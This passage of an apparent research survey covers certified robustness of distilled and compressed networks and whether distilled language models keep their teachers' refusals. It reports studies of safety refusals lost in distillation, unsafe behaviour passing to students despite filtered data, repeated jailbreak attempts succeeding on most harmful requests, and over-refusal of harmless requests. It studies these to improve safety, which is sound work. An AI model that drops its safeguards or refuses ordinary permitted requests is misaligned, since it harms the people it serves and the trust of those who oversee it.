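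The teacher doesn't have to be very robust. At ε = 8/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.9% with a robust teacher and 35.4% with an ordinary one. Some of the benefit may come from soft targets in general, as in Mason-Williams and colleagues' tests with uniform targets. Giving the teacher the altered image, as AdaAD does, lowered the certified accuracy to 35.0%.

Which of the two methods is better depends on who ran the comparison. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.8% of images and AD-CERT certified 65.2%. De Palma's CC-Dist students averaged 64.4%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the training set-up, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow it. CC-Dist had the higher standard accuracy in these comparisons.

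Changing the architecture can improve certified accuracy more than adding a teacher. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any distillation, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9%, much lower than AD-CERT's.

### Keeping certificates through compression

Neither CC-Dist nor AD-CERT compresses the network. In the main tests of both, the student and teacher share the same seven-layer architecture, so the results show that a teacher can help certified training, but not that a much smaller student would do as well. De Palma suggests trying larger teachers next.

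Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, address compression directly, though through pruning and quantization instead of distillation. Their method, CACTUS, trains one network so that its compressed versions also remain certifiable. If C is a set that contains the full network and some compressed versions of it, the loss is

L_CACTUS = average over g in C of [ λ · L_std(g) + (1 − λ) · L_cert(g) ]

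L_std is the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images. For L_cert, CACTUS uses SABR, which computes interval bounds over a small box around an attacked image instead of over the whole ball. For pruning, each update uses the full network and a copy with 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights removed. The gradients pass directly back to the full network because the copy's remaining weights are a subset of the full network's weights.

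Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS instead searches for the weight changes, each at most η, that raise the loss most. It then trains the network to lower the loss under those changes. Xu and Singh prove that the loss under the exact worst changes is at least as high as the loss after rounding, provided the rounding step is no larger than η. The gradient search used in practice only approximates the worst changes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the trained network.

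The table gives certified accuracy before and after quantization to 8 bits. SABR is a certified training method that does not account for compression, and QA-IBP is an earlier method designed for 8-bit networks.

| Data and ε | SABR | QA-IBP | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.2 → 56.1 | 98.3 → 95.2 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4 → 15.2 | 92.1 → 91.2 | 92.9 → 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.8 → 17.9 | 58.3 → 56.9 | 60.7 → 58.3 |
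| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.1 → 1.1 | 22.5 → 20.8 | 32.7 → 28.8 |

In the last row, compression removed nearly all of the ordinary certified network's guarantee, although the network's standard accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 42.2%. Xu and Singh's quantization procedure may be unusually damaging, which would make this loss larger than usual. Even at 16 bits, SABR's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 dropped from 79.2% to 67.2%, whereas 16-bit rounding barely changed the weights of the aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues studied.

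Pruning did less damage. After one method removed 70% of the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 62.8% to 54.9% for SABR, but only from 61.9% to 61.6% for CACTUS. In Xu and Singh's results, CACTUS outperformed every other method on pruned networks with at least two exceptions, although they report only one. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a specialised pruning method called NRSLoss had a higher certified accuracy at both pruning levels.

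A network trained for both pruning and quantization is less robust after either one than a network trained for that one alone. On CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 8/255, its certified accuracy was 31.2% after pruning and 27.5% after 8-bit quantization, each about 1.3 points lower.

### Shallower students

A shallow student can be easier to certify than its deep teacher. Some experiments combined distillation with convex relaxations, the family of bounding methods that includes linear bound propagation. The shallow students had larger certified regions around their inputs than their teachers, both when the teachers had ordinary training and when they were robust.

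Bounds tend to loosen at every layer, so a student with fewer layers can have a larger certified region than a deeper network without resisting larger changes. The larger region is still an advantage for a developer who needs a proof, as it was with Fan and colleagues' less steep student.

### What does not carry over to other safety properties

Robust distillation relies on each training image having its own region, a ball around the image, where one target is suitable throughout. Most safety properties lack this structure. CC-Dist and AD-CERT both run the teacher only at the centre of each ball. An aircraft rule, by contrast, covers a fixed range of situations, some of which may contain no training data, and the best advisory can vary within that range. A developer would have to query the teacher throughout the range, and the interval bounds would have to cover a much larger set than a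 ball of radius 8/255.

Training a student for robustness can conflict with other safety rules. It rewards the student for giving the same answer to neighbouring inputs, which could eliminate the narrow ranges of inputs where a collision-avoidance system needs to advise a turn.

The scores also mean different things. A certified accuracy of 65% is a very good result on CIFAR-10, but a student that obeyed an aircraft rule in only 65% of situations would have failed. The CIFAR-10 proofs cover only that 65% of test images, and no images outside the test set.

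A student that resists one kind of change may not resist another. One of Lee and Chung's student networks classified 50.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy averaged 27.2% against six types of attack that were not used in its training, including larger changes and changes of a different shape.

The certified loss itself transfers to other properties because it is a property term based on bound propagation. A developer could replace the ball around each image with the input region covered by an aircraft rule, keep the distillation term, and verify the student afterwards.

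## Do distilled language models keep their teachers' refusals?

Researchers cannot write the rule "never help with a harmful request" as a safety property for a verifier to prove, because they have no agreed formal definition of a harmful request or a safe response. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, note that safety training has no ground-truth signal, unlike training on problems with known solutions. Researchers instead send a model a set of test requests, have a judge (usually another language model) label the responses, and report the share that are harmful. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a rate of 0% on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

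The student is usually an instruction-tuned model, whose developers have already trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If it is less safe than its teacher after distillation, it may have failed to acquire the teacher's refusals or lost its own. To tell which, researchers have to test the student before distillation as well. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distillation usually check only how well the student does its tasks.

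A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Distillation can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities or train it on the teacher's written responses.

### Copying refusals in ten languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make three students safer by training them on responses from a safer model, OpenAI's o1-mini. This teacher gave harmful responses to 3.1% of the test requests. The training set contained its responses to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.5% of the total parameters. They then tested the students on 3,150 other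 prompts, also in ten languages.

All three students started out less safe than the teacher, and two became clearly worse. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers also ran a version that used only the teacher's simple refusals.

| Student | Harmful: before | All responses | Simple refusals | Maths: before | All responses | Simple refusals |
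|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |

The 19.7% and 8.6% figures are averages over several training runs. Llama's rise was not statistically significant, although the model gave fewer safe responses and more that the judge marked as invalid (garbled or irrelevant). Gemma and Qwen lost refusals they already had, since a student that learned nothing from the teacher would not have changed.

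Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many of the teacher's responses were not plain refusals. Another model classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject while staying within safe limits. The second is that the students magnified the teacher's weaknesses. The third, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a narrow task erases earlier learning.

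The results with simple refusals count against forgetting as the main cause. Those students lost about as much maths ability as the others, yet Qwen and Llama became safer than they had been before distillation. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the first two explanations, because using only simple refusals also removes the remaining tenth or so of the responses, which would probably include any harmful answers from the teacher.

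Training all the weights instead of using LoRA left Gemma at 19.8%, and no learning rate tried gave a net improvement. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. Gemma models did badly at both sizes, so the type of model may matter more than its size.

Swahili and Javanese appeared only in the test. In these languages, Llama's harmful responses fell by about 3 points after distillation. Qwen's invalid responses fell by about 10 points, but its harmful responses increased. A low rate of harmful responses can therefore simply mean that a student understands a language too poorly to give a harmful answer.

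The judge, GPT-4o, seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Of 300 sampled responses, it labelled 150 unsafe and people labelled 136. Individual disagreements could cancel out in these totals, but the judge's error could explain Gemma's increase only if it changed after distillation.

### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

The training data need not mention anything dangerous. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three student models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, such as requests to summarise a text. Each teacher was a larger model, usually from the same series as its student. The loss weighted the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers equally.

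The experiment compared the same data formatted with and without a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Every student was then tested for safety in its usual chat format. The table shows harmful-response rates on two sets of requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, and a usefulness score based on word overlap with reference answers.

| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
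|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before distillation | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| | Without chat template | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| | With chat template | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Before distillation | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| | Without chat template | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| | With chat template | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Before distillation | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
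| | Without chat template | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| | With chat template | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on both tests. Much of this damage also occurred without a teacher, when the models trained on the reference answers alone. After that training, Gemma scored 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and Qwen scored 31.9% on HarmBench, both slightly worse than after distillation. The teacher added harm most clearly for Llama, which scored 22.5% on HarmBench after training without a teacher and 39.8% after distillation.

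Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's chat template drives the loss, but their test suggests that using the template for both teacher and student matters more. The rates rose by 1 to 2 points above their starting values when only the student used it, and moved by less than 1 point either way when only the teacher did. The large increases came when both used it. Students with mismatched templates may also have kept their refusals because they learned less from their teachers, which would make mismatching less useful as a safeguard.

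The researchers also measured a "refusal direction" in the students, defined as the difference between their average internal activations for harmful and for harmless requests. After distillation with the chat template, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the original, where 1 means no change. Without the template, the similarity was at least 0.97. Llama's harmful responses on HarmBench still more than doubled without the template, so preserving the direction does not guarantee that refusals survive.

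Training without the template protects the student less well when users also leave it out. In that format, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after it, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who can download a model can choose how to format a request, so its developer should test it in more than one format.

### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek distilled R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, into several existing Qwen and Llama models by training them on its output. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, in every safety test, the distilled model it tested was less safe than the same model before distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found mixed results for six distilled models tested in Chinese. Their accuracy at identifying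 risky content fell by 2.17%, while some harmful-response rates improved.

Training on R1's safe responses does not reliably solve the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified five risky patterns in the reasoning behind those responses. For one student, removing four of them made no difference, but also removing the fifth, which the paper calls "weak vacillation", cut the harmful-response rate from 45.0% to 21.0%. Like the boundary responses in the multilingual study, this reasoning ends safely but seems to be a poor example for a student to copy.

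A safer teacher does not necessarily produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had reasoning models explain how a written safety policy applied to each request, and trained six students on the explanations. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer. Small teachers did clearly weaken students' general abilities. One student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its score on tests of these abilities after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

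The student acquired the teacher's style of reasoning but kept some of its original behaviour, to which the researchers trace its remaining unsafe responses. On these responses, the student's token probabilities and internal activations stayed closer to those it had before distillation. When the researchers sampled eight responses to a request that had drawn a harmful one, often more than half were safe. Choosing the response whose activations least resembled the original model's cut harmful responses by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores on two general tests by 8% and 11%.

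### Refusals that survive further training

Two students can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily later training removes their refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher whose developers had built safety into its original training data instead of adding it afterwards. The student was an ordinary model of the same size, with 1.7 billion weights.

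They compared two kinds of distillation. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns to match its probabilities along them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response y to a prompt x, and the teacher gives its own probabilities at each token. The loss is

L = E_{y∼student} [ Σ_l KL(p_l ‖ q_l) ]

where p_l and q_l are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the l-th token, given everything the student has written so far. This matters because a student in use continues from its own words, including openings that the teacher would never write. Off-policy data may contain no such openings.

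All the models also received ordinary safety training. The researchers then trained each one on school maths problems and tested it again. The table gives average harmful-response rates on four benchmarks.

| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4 |
| Student, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0 |
| Student, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5 |
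| Student, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2 |

Before the maths training, the on-policy student would have looked as safe as its teacher on a safety test. Afterwards, its rate of unsafe responses was more than six times the teacher's, although still far below the other students'. It lost its advantage over the other students when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, while the teacher remained much safer. This study used only one safety-pretrained teacher.

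A student can also copy its teacher's unsafe behaviour, and checking the training data is not enough to rule this out. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a 34-point rise in one unsafe behaviour even though the researchers had filtered the data.

### Letting the student write its own refusals

Developers have no written rule for refusals that they could turn into a property term, so they need a substitute, such as a guard model that classifies responses or a teacher that reliably refuses.

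In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train a student with a guard model but no outside teacher. They add an instruction to each harmful request, saying that it is harmful and that the student should refuse. The student writes its reasoning and refusal, and the guard model discards any response it classifies as unsafe. The student answers harmless requests without the instruction. They then train the student on the accepted responses to both kinds of request, with the added instruction removed.

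The argument for using the student's own words is that they require the smallest change. Let p be the student's distribution of responses to a request, α the share that the guard accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any training distribution r that contains only acceptable responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term doesn't depend on r. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so the student's own accepted responses are the closest possible target. An outside teacher makes the second term nonzero, by an amount that depends on how much its responses differ from the student's. The instruction to refuse also makes it nonzero, but without that instruction an unsafe student would produce few refusals to learn from. A small divergence suggests that training will disturb other abilities less, but it doesn't show that the student will be safer.

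On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1 to 78.4. SafeChain, which distils safe responses from the full R1 model, raised the rate of harmful responses from 35.1% to 41.2% on HarmBench and from 4.5% to 39.0% on StrongReject, so here too, distilling safe responses removed refusals that the student already had. ThinkSafe had the best combined safety score on six of seven models. On the seventh, a different outside-teacher method was safer but refused more harmless requests and did worse at reasoning.

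These figures may overstate how well ThinkSafe works, because versions of the same guard, Llama Guard 3, selected the training responses and judged the harmfulness of the results. If the guard consistently misses some kind of harmful response, the student can learn to give such responses without the test detecting them. The method also relies on the student recognising harm when told to, which a model without earlier safety training may not be able to do.

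### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of zero but is useless. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a method that teaches short, immediate refusals lowered Qwen3-0.6B's harmful-response rate on HarmBench from 68.4% to 43.9%, but it also made the model refuse 83.6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. With ThinkSafe, the model refused 6.4% of them.

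XSTest alone can miss the problem. Fu and colleagues retrained five models with SafeChain, ThinkSafe and their own method, OPSA, and also tested them on WildBenign, a second set of harmless requests. OPSA is an on-policy version of the same idea. The student writes responses without an extra instruction, and a frozen copy of the student that receives the instruction acts as the teacher. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

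| Training | Harmful responses | XSTest refused | WildBenign refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 67.9 |

ThinkSafe seems to over-refuse very little on XSTest, but it refused 8% to 27% of the harmless requests from WildBenign, depending on the model. OPSA did better on average but not always, and it refused 21% on Qwen3-1.7B. Fu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so these rates may not match those of Lee and colleagues' students. A developer who relied on the combined safety score could still overlook these refusals, because WildBenign makes up only a fifth of the score.

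On-policy training also takes longer. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, it took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three. The resulting models were similarly safe, and the one trained on-policy scored slightly better on reasoning.

A persistent attacker can succeed on most harmful requests even when the average success rate per attempt is low. Against one family of attacks on Qwen3-8B, only 0.7% of attempts succeeded after OPSA and 1.4% after ThinkSafe. But at least one attempt succeeded for 61.6% of the 159 harmful requests after OPSA, and for 90.6% after ThinkSafe.

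### Steering the teacher and limiting the loss

Instructing a model doesn't always make it a good teacher. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance collapses late in a response if the student started it badly, and that changes in style obscure the safety signal. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) traces a collapse in training to the instructed teacher and recalibrates that teacher first.

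Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, change the teacher's activations instead. They compute a refusal direction d from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then add it to the activations h at one layer of a copy of the student:

h* = h + d

This steered copy refuses almost everything, including harmless requests. Copying it in full would make the student useless, so the loss covers only a set S of 50 tokens that steering makes much more likely, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". To find them, the researchers compare the steered and unsteered probabilities along the teacher's refusals and count how often each token is among those that rise most. The student then writes responses to 100 harmful requests, and training minimises

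L = Σ_{v∈S} p_s(v) · log( p_s(v) / p_t(v) )

at each token, where p_s and p_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities.

The sum leaves out all but 50 tokens, so a perfect copy does not minimise it. Each term is smallest when p_s(v) is p_t(v) divided by e, or about 37% of the teacher's value. This may help the student keep its other abilities, but it also trains the student less strongly to refuse. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1 removes this effect. When Li and colleagues did this on Qwen2.5-7B, harmful responses fell further, but general ability dropped by 3 points.

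The table shows average harmful-response rates on seven benchmarks and average scores on five tests of general ability, before and after SafeSteer. (The paper gives a final rate of 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but the seven scores average 1.60%.)

| Model | Harmful responses | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.6% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
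| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

SafeSteer preserved general ability well, but these models already refused most harmful requests, and the gain on Llama-3-8B is tiny. The method is also sensitive to the choice of tokens. When the researchers selected them from the unsteered model's responses, the set filled with line breaks, and Llama-3-8B's rate on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

Over-refusal is the obvious risk, because the teacher refuses everything and the training includes no harmless requests. The main results don't measure it directly. One general test compares the students' answers to ordinary instructions with a weaker model's, and their win rates fell by only 1 to 2 points, so they evidently still answer such instructions. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a harder test.

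### A formula for reliability and safety

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, borrow a model from statistical physics to describe both kinds of failure. They define R as the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and S as the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. With logit(u) = ln(u / (1 − u)), their central relation is

logit(R) + logit(S) = K

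K measures how well the model tells hazardous requests from ordinary ones, and A measures its overall tendency to refuse. Raising A makes the model refuse more hazardous requests (higher S) and answer fewer ordinary ones (lower R), but it doesn't change K. If K is 3.47, a model that answers 85% of ordinary requests refuses 85% of hazardous ones. A model with the same K that answers 95% of ordinary requests refuses only 63% of hazardous ones.

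The equation can be tested only by checking whether K stays constant while A varies, because any pair of values for R and S gives some K. Du and colleagues checked this on published data from a model with an adjustable refusal threshold and found an average K of 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16. This supports the formula for thresholds, but the data did not involve distillation.

The formula is still useful for comparing remedies. With R taken from WildBenign and S from WildJailbreak, its harmful counterpart in Fu and colleagues' tests, K for Qwen3-8B is about 5.7 before safety training, 5.4 after ThinkSafe and 5.5 after OPSA. On these requests, both methods made the model more inclined to refuse without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. K fell for three of the other four models, and the fourth has no finite starting value because it refused nothing on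 WildBenign. The starting values are rough because each is probably based on one or two refusals.

The part of the theory that deals with distillation fits the evidence less well. It adds a shift to the student's log-odds of answering a request x:

B(x) = 2 · artanh( m(x) · tanh γ )

Here m(x) is the teacher's probability of answering minus its probability of refusing, and γ is how strongly the teacher and student are coupled. If the teacher refuses more than half of hazardous requests, B is negative for those requests, so under the equation distillation must make the student safer. With γ = 0.5 and a harmful-response rate of 3.1% for the teacher, o1-mini, Gemma's rate should have fallen from 5.0% to about 2.0%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 19.7%. The equation has no term for what a student forgets during training, or for safe responses that make the student less safe when it trains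 on them.

Du and colleagues also predict what happens when each student becomes the next teacher. Each smaller student starts with discrimination lower than its teacher's by a fraction a, and distillation restores some of it. If the students start with no overall bias towards answering or refusing and the coupling is weak, K falls to zero over the generations unless γ is greater than a. With a strong bias either way, K may persist only if the first teacher's K is above a threshold. They report no measurements of repeated distillation.
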